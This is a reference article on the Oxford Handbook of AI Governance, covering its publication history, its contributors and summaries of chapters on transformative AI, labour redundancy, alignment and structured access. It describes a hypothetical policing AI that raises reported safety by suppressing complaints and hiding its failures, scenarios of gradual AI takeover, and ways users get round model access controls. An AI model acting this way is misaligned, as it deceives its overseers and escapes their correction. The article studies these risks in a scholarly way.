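# The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance (2022–2024)

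## How the handbook was made, what it contains and how it was received

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* is a reference book of 49 chapters on how societies govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how AI affects the institutions that govern it. Seven academics edited it and about eighty people wrote for it. Oxford University Press had put the first chapters online by February 2022 and published the complete book in 2024. Most of the contributors had finished their drafts before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

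"Oxford Handbook" is the name of a series from Oxford University Press. On its *Oxford Handbooks* page, the press describes the books as surveys of original research in one subject, made up of essays that it commissions from leading figures and aimed at scholars and graduate students. The press counted more than 1,400 handbooks in 18 subjects in its *Oxford Handbooks Online Flyer* (2024). Contributors must survey a debate but may also take a side in it, and several in this handbook do.

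### The editors and their subject

Four of the seven editors hold posts in public administration or public policy, which partly explains the book's shape. According to Oxford University Press's Indian page for the handbook (2025), they are Justin Bullock of the University of Washington, Yu-Che Chen of the University of Nebraska at Omaha, Matthew Young of Leiden University and Johannes Himmelreich of Syracuse University, who is also affiliated with Syracuse's philosophy department. Valerie Hudson is a scholar of international affairs at Texas A&M University, Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Baobao Zhang is a political scientist at Syracuse. Korinek and Zhang also had roles at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation with which many of the book's contributors are affiliated.

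In the opening chapter, *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe defines AI governance descriptively as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. He also defines it normatively, as the aspiration that these lead to good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Governments supply only part of AI governance, which also includes company rules about who may use a model and customs among researchers about what to leave unpublished.

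Three more terms recur throughout the handbook's more speculative chapters. *Transformative AI* is AI that would change welfare, wealth or power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. (This combines two definitions that Dafoe quotes, one from his own earlier work and one from the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky.) The definition is based on the size of the effect, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Dafoe treats it as one aspect of the wider control problem of how human intentions can govern what an advanced AI does. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known example in this literature is a badly aligned and very capable AI, though Dafoe also worries about rivalry between great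 powers.

According to the abstract in the Bavarian libraries' shared catalogue (2024), the handbook covers both how AI influences systems of governance and how systems of governance influence AI. Only the second subject fits Dafoe's definition. The first includes the use of AI by public agencies, so the handbook has a chapter on adjudication at the US Social Security Administration, a topic few people who worry about transformative AI would consider part of their field.

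### From online chapters to a printed book

The press published the handbook piecemeal. A cataloguer at Princeton University Library (2022), working from the handbook's home page on 10 February 2022, described it as still in development. According to the accompanying note, individual articles would go online ahead of print, and the table of contents would grow as more of them passed review. The press usually publishes its handbooks this way and calls the approach "digital-first".

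As a result, a single chapter can have three dates. Dafoe dates Korinek and Megan Juelfs's chapter on the future of work to 2022. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for AI systems that act in the physical world, dates it to April 2023 and gives the page numbers of the printed book. A library that owns the hardback will list the book under 2024.

The hardback's publication date is uncertain because booksellers' dates differ by almost eight months. In Australia, Abbey's (2024) gives 26 February 2024 and Readings (2024) gives 19 April. The American trade listing Bookwire (2024) gives April and a price of $220. In Britain, Speedy Hen (2024) took pre-orders for 20 June, while the Portobello Bookshop (2024) gives 17 October. The German seller Schweitzer (2024) also gives 17 October for the hardback but dates the e-book to April.

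The book most likely came out in the United States in April and reached the British and European trade in October, after a June date had slipped. February seems to have been an earlier target that the press missed. An April release also fits the *Virtual Book Launch* (2024) that two research groups at Purdue University held on 22 April, where the book was billed as new. The Bavarian catalogue record, dated 13 May 2024, is further evidence for April. It already includes contents pages scanned by Bamberg's university library, so at least one German library seems to have had the book five months before the German seller's date. The press's Indian page doesn't help date the first release because it gives a date only for the Indian hardback, 31 October 2025. That edition is priced at 2,450 rupees, a small fraction of the American price.

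Free copies were available sooner than any of these editions. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) posted their full chapter, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, as a preprint nearly two years before the American hardback came out. The chapter is also the clearest example of the book's time lag. To show how quickly AI was improving, Whittlestone and Clarke point to GPT-3, "the latest language model from OpenAI at the time of writing", and are impressed that it can turn plain descriptions into working code and serve as a chatbot "in limited contexts". OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. By the time the American hardback went on sale, ChatGPT was well over a year old and GPT-4 had been out for a year.

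The law also changed in that interval. Whittlestone and Clarke discuss the European Union's AI regulation as a proposal from the European Commission, but the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, a month before the book appeared. The 2024 publication date is therefore a poor guide to what the contributors knew when they wrote. This doesn't make Whittlestone and Clarke's arguments wrong. They use GPT-3 to argue that larger models would keep getting more capable, which was a good prediction.

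### What the nine parts contain

The printed book has 1,077 numbered pages. It opens with a joint introduction by the editors, followed by nine parts, each with its own editor or pair of editors. Each part's page count below runs from the first page of its first chapter to the start of the next part.

| Part | Editor | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and overview | Bullock | 5 | 108 |
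| 2. Value foundations | Himmelreich | 7 | 124 |
| 3. Developing a regulatory ecosystem | Hudson | 6 | 130 |
| 4. Frameworks and approaches | Chen and Young | 4 | 78 |
| 5. Assessment and implementation | Young and Chen | 5 | 92 |
| 6. AI governance from the ground up | Zhang | 5 | 88 |
| 7. Economic dimensions | Korinek | 5 | 138 |
| 8. Domestic policy applications | Himmelreich | 5 | 102 |
| 9. International politics | Bullock | 7 | 162 |

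Parts two, four, five, seven and eight cover ethics, public administration, economics and domestic policy. They fill a little over half of the book, with 26 of the 49 chapters and about 530 of the roughly 1,020 pages between the introduction and the index. Philosophers wrote most of the ethics part, which covers fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability, power, structural injustice and community. Parts four and five are largely about public bodies, including what automation does to an agency, how transparent it should be and where AI enters the policy cycle. They also contain Inioluwa Deborah Raji's chapter on audits of AI systems and Roel Dobbe's on system safety, which both apply well beyond government. The economics chapters discuss unemployment, shared prosperity and the economic basis of democracy, and include the longest chapter in the volume, Daron Acemoglu's 47-page "Harms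 of AI". The domestic policy part takes adjudication, surveillance, smart cities, health care and consumer finance in turn.

Some chapters are oddly placed. The sixth part is meant to present governance from the ground up, through the views of the public, affected communities and activists inside technology companies. It includes chapters on public opinion and workers, but also Toby Shevlane's chapter on how developers might control access to their models, which is a proposal for companies and has little to do with those groups' views.

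How much of the book is about transformative AI or catastrophe? The answer depends on the rule. A fairly strict one is to count a chapter only if its main subject is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, or harm that would be catastrophic for a whole society, and to leave out chapters that touch on such things in passing. Four chapters then qualify:

- Dafoe's overview, which puts its emphasis on AI far more advanced than today's.
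- Whittlestone and Clarke's survey. It gives space to benefits and to present harms, but follows most of its five kinds of harm through to an extreme case, such as weapons of mass destruction or humans losing control of the future.
- Ben Garfinkel's comparison of AI with earlier technologies that changed history.
- Korinek and Juelfs's chapter on an economy that may have no work left for people.

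Three more chapters are borderline because their arguments apply about as well to ordinary AI. These are Korinek and Avital Balwit's chapter on alignment, Daniel Susskind's on technological unemployment, and Shevlane's on access to models. The estimate is therefore four to seven of the 49 chapters, or roughly 8 to 14 per cent. Counting every chapter on military AI as a chapter on catastrophe would give a higher figure, since the ninth part has three chapters on military AI, but judging by their titles, they are about diplomacy, the balance of power and NATO policy.

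These few chapters also come from a small circle. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, which dates from before publication, gives every author's affiliation at the time. Nine people wrote the seven chapters, and six of the nine had positions at one or more of four British institutes: the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dafoe had by then also joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Members of this circle wrote the book's first four chapters, which gives them more prominence than their numbers would.

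Most of the authors on the same list worked in the United States or Europe, although the publisher says they provide "a global perspective". Others were at universities in Mexico, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and Canada, and one had a second post in Dubai. Nobody on the list has an affiliation in mainland China, India, Africa or South America. Marie-Therese Png, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the chapter on the role of the Global South in AI governance. Affiliation is a crude measure because it doesn't show where people grew up or what they study, but this still seems a real gap for a book with seven chapters on international politics.

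### Reviews and use

Vahid Nick Pay reviewed the handbook for the journal *AI & Society*. The review was on PhilArchive's list of forthcoming work (2024) by 22 June 2024, about two months after the American release. The journal published the three-page review the following year as Nick Pay (2025), *AI governance*.

Kevin Macnish reviewed the handbook for *Computer Law & Security Review*, and the press quotes the review on its sales page. A publisher's chosen extract is unlikely to include complaints, so it is poor evidence of Macnish's overall opinion. Even so, the praise is measured. Macnish calls the book "a fair starting point" for seeing how different disciplines approach the problem, and recommends it to undergraduates and to academics new to the field. Macnish also describes "many of the chapters", which implies not all, as well written and clear. The press describes the series as offering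 new perspectives to scholars and graduate students, a slightly different readership from the one Macnish suggests. It also quotes much warmer praise from Thomas Schürmann of Delphi Nexus Stack, who calls the book a must-read.

Macnish would give the book to beginners, and at least one course has used part of it that way. In autumn 2025 Kristian Repo reformatted Dafoe's chapter for students of a course called FAIS Governance, who began with this text, by then about three years old. *Embodied AI*, the paper that cites Korinek and Juelfs, dates from September 2025. Two cases are thin evidence of influence, but both used only one of the book's 49 chapters, as one would expect with a $220 book whose authors had been giving parts of it away since 2022.

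## Transformative AI and catastrophic risk in the handbook

Before the handbook appeared, researchers had produced long lists of AI's possible effects, including those on jobs, surveillance and the balance of military power. In the opening chapter, Dafoe seeks a theory that could generate such a list. He proposes looking at AI through three "lenses": as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. With each lens, he compares AI to older inventions whose effects historians already partly understand. He offers the results as hypotheses.

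### Dafoe's three lenses

A *general purpose technology* feeds into many activities and prompts further inventions in them, as steam engines and electricity did. Such technologies make economies grow, so AI could in principle leave everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers. They also shift wealth and power, and the resulting losses are hard to insure against because they are hard to identify. People who expect to lose may resist, by anything from lobbying for protection to revolution. States compete over these technologies because no country can remain a great power without them. Arms control is difficult because peaceful and military uses are hard to separate.

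The contributors differ on how fast this will happen. Dafoe thinks AI will plausibly transform politics and economies faster than most earlier general purpose technologies did. In the handbook's fourth chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from technologies such as electricity and the digital computer. Their effects were broad, but such transformations are typically very gradual and uneven because many frictions slow them. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) take a similar view. They contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated, with general purpose technologies, which keep productivity growth higher for longer by leading to further inventions. They regard generative AI's future effect on productivity as uncertain, and economies have historically been slow to absorb general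 purpose technologies.

But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, Garfinkel thinks the closest parallels are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Electricity would then be a poor guide to the pace of adoption. Much of the delay in adopting it came from work people had to do, such as redesigning factories, and an AI that could replace most labour could do that work too.

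As an *information technology*, AI belongs with writing, the printing press and the telegraph. Digital services cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to supply to each extra customer, and communication networks become more valuable as more people join. Dafoe infers that AI will favour a few very large firms and a few highly paid stars. But consumption may become more equal, since a billionaire and a median earner use much the same maps, films and social networks. He thinks free services are plausibly worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each smartphone user.

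Dafoe's political conclusions are less definite. Mass communication helped build national identities out of local ones, but it also helped scattered people with a common cause, such as environmentalists and Al-Qaeda supporters, find each other. The telegraph and radio let governments direct ambassadors and ship captains who had previously acted on their own judgement. Autonomous weapons could similarly increase central control of armies, since a commander would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to shoot civilians. Dafoe doesn't claim to know whether AI will strengthen the state overall, which is sensible but leaves few political predictions that anyone could check.

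An *intelligence technology* improves an entity's ability to solve cognitive tasks. Examples include tools such as the abacus, systems such as markets and bureaucracies, and agents such as a monarch's chief adviser or an army's general staff. Dafoe considers this lens the least developed of his three and arguably the most important. Even a simple tool can distort decisions. Policymakers, for example, pay too much attention to gross domestic product because they have a number for it. Systems and agents can do more harm because they may work towards something the person in charge doesn't want, and giving them more power then makes the results worse.

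### Armies, corporations and AI

Because some people find out-of-control AI implausible, Dafoe approaches it through familiar cases. The energy company Enron colluded with its accountants to misrepresent its finances. President Kennedy struggled with his military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis, as President Obama later did with commanders who wanted more troops for Afghanistan. Societies restrain their armies and companies with a patchwork of measures, such as oversight, transparency rules and whistleblower protection, but these periodically fail. Dafoe describes this as an unsolved political control problem and regards the control of AI as analogous.

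Social scientists call the common structure a *principal-agent problem*, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but knows things the principal doesn't. An advanced AI might also be far more intelligent than its principal, who then might not know what questions to ask.

Dafoe wants political scientists to work on alignment, and the comparison gives them a good reason to do so. It is weaker evidence that their methods will be enough. Civilian control of an army relies on insiders who object, leak or resign, and on overseers about as clever as the people they oversee. An army of AI systems might have no such insiders, as his example of officers and civilians suggests. He also expects the two control problems to make each other worse, as AI gives more power to particular companies and armed forces.

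### Four clusters of risk

Dafoe groups the extreme risks into four clusters:

- **Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism.** Labour's share of income falls, which weakens the relative equality that democracy rests on. Surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons make totalitarian rule more robust.
- **Great-power war.** Military crises escalate faster than people can manage, or AI gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first.
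- **Failures of control, alignment and political order.** AI systems, or the organisations that AI makes more powerful, escape the control of the people they should serve.
- **Value erosion.** Competition leads people to give up things they value because doing so brings an advantage.

Only one of these clusters involves an AI that disobeys its operator. The others could arise from systems that do exactly what their operators ask, so most of the list would remain possible even with a complete technical solution to alignment.

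Dafoe recommends *scalable governance*, meaning work on pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. His model is AI safety research, where people who had begun with thought experiments about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) added experiments on existing systems. He hopes this approach can also ease the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about human extinction, because much of their work overlaps.

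How far governance can scale depends on the institutions. Dafoe asks of any problem who bears the *externalities*, the effects on others that the person acting doesn't have to account for, and whether an existing institution has the authority and competence to deal with them. Self-driving cars are a fairly easy case because traffic safety agencies already have roughly the right remit, although they would need to learn to test software in simulators and prepare for someone hacking a whole fleet at once. What they learn about testing could be useful for much more powerful systems, but their authority doesn't extend to a foreign army. Dafoe also thinks the needed institutions get harder to build the further a problem lies from any existing one. Scalable governance therefore looks more promising for developing technical skills than for preventing war between great powers.

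### Value erosion and the future of work

Many discussions of AI competition focus on rivals cutting corners on safety because caution slows them down. Dafoe generalises this to anything people value that hurts their performance in a high-stakes contest, such as privacy or equality. He also cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed breaking up the company, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Over a long period, the organisations, countries or autonomous AIs that compete best could spread and lock in their values, however poor these are, even if no accident happens and nobody wants this result.

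One objection is that technology and competition have advanced together for centuries, and people are on the whole much better off. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic Revolution. It did improve after the Industrial Revolution, but perhaps because machines made human labour more productive and national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end these conditions if it replaces more labour than it assists and if governments no longer need their citizens' support.

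This reply is plausible but conditional. Somebody who credits reformers and trade unions with the gains of the last two centuries could object that Dafoe leaves out politics. Dafoe could answer that a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also thinks that AI's impact could differ from that of earlier automation, because AI automates cognitive tasks, spreads globally, has general uses and matters to national security. Carvalho accepts that AI could instead lead to great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

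*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), an expanded version of the handbook's chapter 37, considers whether human labour could lose its value and separates three concerns that are easy to confuse.

*Labour-saving progress* reduces the demand for labour at given prices, so wages fall even as output grows. The real wages of less educated American workers have already stagnated or fallen, and automation accounts for most of the decline.

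*Perfect substitutability* means that machines can do any work that people do. Let *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) be what an economy produces with an amount of labour *ℓ* and an amount of machinery *m*. Labour is perfectly substitutable if some extra machinery Δ*m* can always make up for removing all of it:

*F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*)

*Economic redundancy* adds a condition about cost. If a unit of machinery costs 1 to use and one worker needs *c*₀ to survive, labour is redundant when Δ*m* < *c*₀*ℓ*, meaning that the machines cost less than keeping the workers alive.

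Korinek and Juelfs give an example of how quickly the cost condition could be met once machines can do everything. Suppose replacing a worker with a machine costs $1 billion in the most expensive job, subsistence costs $1,000, and the cost of the machines halves every two years. The machines would have to become a million times cheaper, which would take about 20 halvings, or 40 years. If the cost halved every year, it would take about 20 years.

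Wages can also fall below subsistence even if the economy can't run without human workers. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning. More workers would add little, and in a competitive market the wage depends on what an additional worker contributes.

The most common objection is historical. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) argued in December 2025 that people should be wary of extreme predictions because 200 years of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. Korinek and Juelfs accept the record, and cite the finding that 63.5 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they note that the pattern goes back only about 250 years, and they know of no economic law that makes it continue. They fear that wages could fall too low to live on, not that jobs will run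 out, since markets can create new jobs at a low enough wage.

Another objection comes from trade theory. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever it is least bad at, and perhaps people could do the same alongside machines. Korinek and Juelfs answer that trade theorists take a country's workers as given and don't usually ask whether those workers produce enough to support themselves.

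The objection that seems hardest to dismiss concerns what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs, in which people hire a human for being human. Priests and judges are possible examples. These jobs would survive only if customers could tell a person from a machine, still preferred the person when the machine was better, and had the income to pay. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that enough jobs would meet these conditions, but concede that if enough did, wages could stay above subsistence. Because the preference is a matter of taste, better machines wouldn't necessarily remove it.

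What should a society do if labour does become redundant? Korinek and Juelfs start with one person who has productivity *w* and other income *T*, from capital or benefits. If *w* + *T* is less than *c*₀, the person dies. A person whose other income already covers subsistence should work only if *w* is above a threshold:

*w̄* = *v*′(1) / *u*′(*T* − *c*₀)

The numerator is the value of the first bit of leisure the person would give up, and the denominator is the value of a little more consumption. As *T* grows, extra consumption matters less and the threshold rises, until it is better not to work at all. Korinek and Juelfs extend this to a whole population and conclude that society should phase out work, beginning with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. This is the reverse of welfare systems that push such people into work. Korinek and Juelfs favour an unconditional basic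 income once most people need support.

Their reasoning assumes a planner who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare, but value erosion puts that assumption in doubt. Abundant output would make a basic income affordable, but it would not give a government that no longer needs its citizens a reason to pay one.

In chapter 34, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns of harms that don't depend on AI far more capable than that of 2021. The working-paper version, *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021), begins with damage to competition, privacy and consumer choice. It then covers excessive automation, which holds down wages and feeds inequality without making workers more productive, and damage to political debate. Acemoglu attributes these harms to the way companies and governments use AI, at the expense of workers and citizens, and thinks more competition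 may not be enough to prevent them. He wants regulation that redirects AI research, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence that the harms are imminent or substantial.

His later estimates weaken one part of this case. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) finds that AI is unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation did, because it affects demographic groups more evenly. He still expects it to widen the gap between capital and labour income, which also worries Korinek and Juelfs. Like Acemoglu, they would steer technology towards uses that raise wages, in their case for as long as wages remain an important source of income. Unlike him, they also plan for the possibility that steering fails.

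### Losing control of the future

Whittlestone and Clarke group AI's harms into five kinds: more frequent or more severe conflict, greater exposure to attacks and accidents, concentrated power, a society less able to solve its problems, and the loss of control to AI systems. To illustrate the first, they use the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a trillion-dollar fall in the American stock market that lasted about 36 minutes. Automated military decisions might escalate in a similar way, with no higher authority to halt them.

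The loss-of-control argument starts from the premise that human efforts are currently the only goal-directed process shaping the future. Large-scale automated decision-making would change that. Whittlestone and Clarke rely on two assumptions. The first is that AI will become capable enough to make automating most of the economy's tasks, up to running corporations and critical infrastructure, both possible and desirable. The second is that people may try hard to work out how these systems operate and still be unable to confirm that the systems' goals fully match their operators' intentions.

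They claim only that there is increasing reason to think AI could match people across a broad range of economically useful tasks this century. Forecasts from the period were bolder, though they varied widely. Dafoe cites a survey of machine learning researchers, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, in which the median answers were an 8 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade, 22 per cent within two, and more than 50 per cent by 2060. Korinek and Juelfs report an older survey of researchers in which the 50 per cent point fell in the early 2060s, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a median of 2040. Many of Bostrom's respondents were futurists, which may explain the earlier date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029.

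These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. AI systems in late 2026 can complete long software tasks with little supervision, whereas GPT-3 needed a programmer to prompt it for each piece of code. The figure of 8 per cent for the decade to about 2031 therefore looks low. Automating most of the economy is much harder, and it also requires firms to find automation worthwhile and reorganise around it. As of September 2025, Baily and colleagues could not yet say how much generative AI would raise productivity. So the evidence for what AI can do has grown much faster than the evidence that it is taking over most work. The slow uptake doesn't refute an assumption about the whole century, but it is a reason to doubt that better models will immediately lead to such widespread automation.

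Whittlestone and Clarke considered the alignment assumption the safer of the two. Developers train AI by trial and error, searching for a model that scores well on some objective, and they don't necessarily know how the model produces its behaviour. A good score therefore gives limited assurance about how the model will behave in new situations. This is still broadly true in late 2026, and methods for aligning and monitoring models remain imperfect.

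They stress the danger that AI will optimise what people can measure at the expense of what people value. Suppose a police force deploys AI to make a community safer, and later finds that the system has raised *reported* safety by driving down complaints and hiding information about its failures. Human officials have been tempted to do the same, which makes the example easy to believe, but a journalist or a rival department can often expose them. If the same kind of AI system also handled the complaints and compiled the statistics, there might be nobody in a position to notice the deception, and by the time anyone did, replacing the system might be very difficult or impossible.

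The alignment assumption is modest, so it is hard to dispute but proves less than it may seem to. A system may be aligned even if no one can confirm it. For this uncertainty to lead to lost control, people must also deploy the systems anyway and then find that they can't withdraw them. Whittlestone and Clarke argue that competition pushes companies to deploy without sufficient assurance, and that society comes to depend on what they have deployed. A critic would do best to attack either claim, for instance by arguing that regulators could require evidence of safety before deployment, or that operators could keep a way of running essential services without AI.

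The best-known accounts of an AI takeover, including Bostrom's, involve a single misaligned system that rapidly becomes more intelligent. Whittlestone and Clarke think a gradual takeover may be more plausible. People would hand over one task after another, each time for an understandable reason, and would not quite realise they were losing control until society depended almost entirely on AI. Developments since they wrote look more like the start of a gradual takeover than of a sudden one, with several companies releasing steadily better systems and customers giving them more to do. But harmless automation would look much the same at this stage, so this is weak evidence that people are losing control.

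## Proposals for AI developers and regulators

Whittlestone and Clarke worry that operators can't be sure an AI system is aligned with what they want. But even a perfectly obedient system would leave everyone except its operator unprotected. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the handbook's third chapter, Korinek and Balwit (2022) complain that writers on alignment often refer to "our" goals without saying whose goals they mean.

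"Aligned with Whom? Direct and Social Goals for AI Systems" proposes two standards for alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates and controls it. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

### Obedient systems that harm other people

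Direct alignment requires the operator to work out a goal, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and it can fail at any of these steps. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is listed as "Jonathan". In another, Ted tries to avoid bias by leaving race out of the data for a system that screens job applications, but the system picks up on names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias in the data. Ted's system harms applicants, but it is still a failure of direct alignment because Ted didn't want this either.

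Mark, another invented developer, builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds but also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on regardless, it is a failure of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the code, and better engineering would help only if Mark wanted to fix the problem.

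If Mark carries on, he imposes an externality. Suppose, using invented figures, that he can choose between two versions of the system. The more engaging one earns his company an extra $10 million a year but does $30 million of damage to political life. The company keeps the $10 million, while the damage falls mostly on people who never agreed to it and get no compensation. Mark picks the more engaging version, and society is $20 million worse off.

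A tax equal to the damage would change his mind. If the damage were only $4 million, he would pay the tax and keep the more engaging version, and society should want him to. Korinek and Balwit therefore aim to make operators take externalities into account rather than to eliminate externalities. For instance, they would tax the tracking of individuals, because it intrudes on privacy but has some benefits, and would ban only uses that society considers too harmful to allow.

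Direct and social alignment need different remedies. The remedies for direct alignment are mostly technical. Developers can define goals more carefully, test systems in unfamiliar conditions, and use methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing their behaviour. Operators have good reason to pay for this work because they want their systems to do what they ask. They have much less reason to pay for social alignment, so the pressure to pursue it usually has to come from outside.

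Korinek and Balwit would begin with impact assessments like those that American agencies carry out before building a highway or an airport, because the operator of an AI system may not know about a harm and may prefer not to find out. Professional norms, consumer pressure, laws and taxes could then discourage the harms that are found. They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems, not only to the people who run them. Regulators can test for bias more easily when one algorithm makes all of a bank's loan decisions than when loan officers each make their own.

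But what does society want? Economists often represent its preferences with a *social welfare function*, which gives every possible outcome a score. If *u*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*, a utilitarian function adds everyone's welfare together, while a function named after the philosopher John Rawls counts only the worst-off person:

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ  or  *W* = min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ)

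This approach may appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a score. But there is no general way to combine people's conflicting preferences into a consistent ranking. A majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that every method of combining preferences has this difficulty, except letting one person dictate the result.

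Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system counts as socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that people generally agree on. Larger groups will agree on less, but Korinek and Balwit think almost everyone in the world would accept that AI should not cause human extinction.

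This is a sensible concession, but it makes the standard least demanding where people disagree most. Mark's network violates social alignment only if people generally agree that the polarisation is worse than the loss of engagement, and a polarised society may struggle to agree on that. Korinek and Balwit accept that such conflicts remain, and regard settling them as a central task of AI governance. The distinction is still useful because it shows that a company can solve its own alignment problem without solving the public's.

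### Lending a model without giving it away

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), chapter 31 of the handbook, addresses harm by users. Under *structured access*, people can use an AI model through a controlled interface but don't get a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which keep the equipment and screen each order in case somebody wants to make a biological weapon.

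The developer needs two sorts of control. The first, *use controls*, determines who may use the system and for what. A developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses could build the control into the software by removing medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis.

*Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round these limits. Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can retrain it to restore a missing ability. With the training code and data, they can train a new version without the penalties for unsafe behaviour. Even without these, a user can train an imitation on the original model's answers, which is one reason to limit how many questions each user may ask.

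When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", or which parts of their work they should publish. He thinks they overlooked that software is both information and a tool. People can read and copy a file of model weights, but they can also run it on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights.

His example of what goes wrong otherwise is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Because its replies were often offensive or biased, they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. It was unusable without this code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for any purpose. Releasing more or less information would not have limited people to good uses. The researchers also couldn't take the model back or stop people who had it from passing it on.

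OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently, by keeping the model on its own servers and letting approved customers send it text. This let OpenAI set rules for particular uses. It generally allowed customers to pick out keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also monitor customers, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Developers who built products on GPT-3 could narrow its use further. To make a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, a developer could put a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss an American election, and hope that GPT-3 would follow the pattern.

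Structured access is possible for a model that runs on the user's own computer, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle". Researchers have tried encrypting the weights, distilling a model into a smaller one that is harder to adapt, and making a model so sensitive that changing its weights ruins it. A determined user may still get past these defences, and the developer can't see what happens on someone else's machine. Shevlane therefore prefers cloud services except where they are impractical, as in a self-driving car, which can't depend on a constant internet connection. Cloud services can also be too expensive for a university laboratory, so he suggests a shared organisation that would host many developers' models and decide who could use them.

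Shevlane described offering models through interfaces that the developer controls as an emerging paradigm. It is now the usual way to sell a leading model, and in late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer their strongest public models this way. OpenAI was already doing so when he wrote, partly for commercial reasons, and a company that charges for access has a motive not to give its product away, so the practice isn't evidence that the companies got the idea from his chapter.

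The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and only some months behind the best closed models. Structured access therefore delays the spread of dangerous capabilities more than it prevents it. If a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software, a similar model may be free to download some months later, and nobody will be able to recall it. The delay is useful if people repair the flaws in that time, but Shevlane's case for cloud services is weaker if users turned away by one developer can soon download a substitute.

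### Who decides what users may do

OpenAI's rules also show how much depends on the developer's judgement. In 2021 OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in November 2022 it released its own, ChatGPT. It may have had good reasons to change course, since it had learned more about its models by then. But a developer's control over its models allows it to relax rules to make money as well as to withdraw harmful capabilities.

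Shevlane anticipates the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He answers that the companies needn't make the decisions alone. Governments already forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could likewise set rules about which capabilities developers may offer to whom. They could also require developers to let outside researchers study their models.

He then questions whether giving models away would spread power. Drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to do something from power over what others may do. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no say in how anyone else uses it. If "democratising" AI means making collective decisions about the technology, open release can make that harder, because the decisions won't bind people who already have their own copies. The weak also don't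 always benefit most from a new tool. When handcuffs become widely available, the police gain more than the people they arrest, and an employee who gets hold of workplace surveillance software still can't use it on their employer.

The handcuffs example is a good answer to the assumption that wider access must mean more equality. It is less persuasive for AI in general, because handcuffs are useful mainly to people with legal authority, whereas anyone can use a model to write or program. A downloaded copy of a model also protects its owner from a developer who raises prices, changes the rules or closes an account. In Hohfeld's terms this is only a freedom, but it limits the developer's power. Shevlane's reply that governments could supervise access is stronger, but it depends on their doing so.

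### Permits for AI systems

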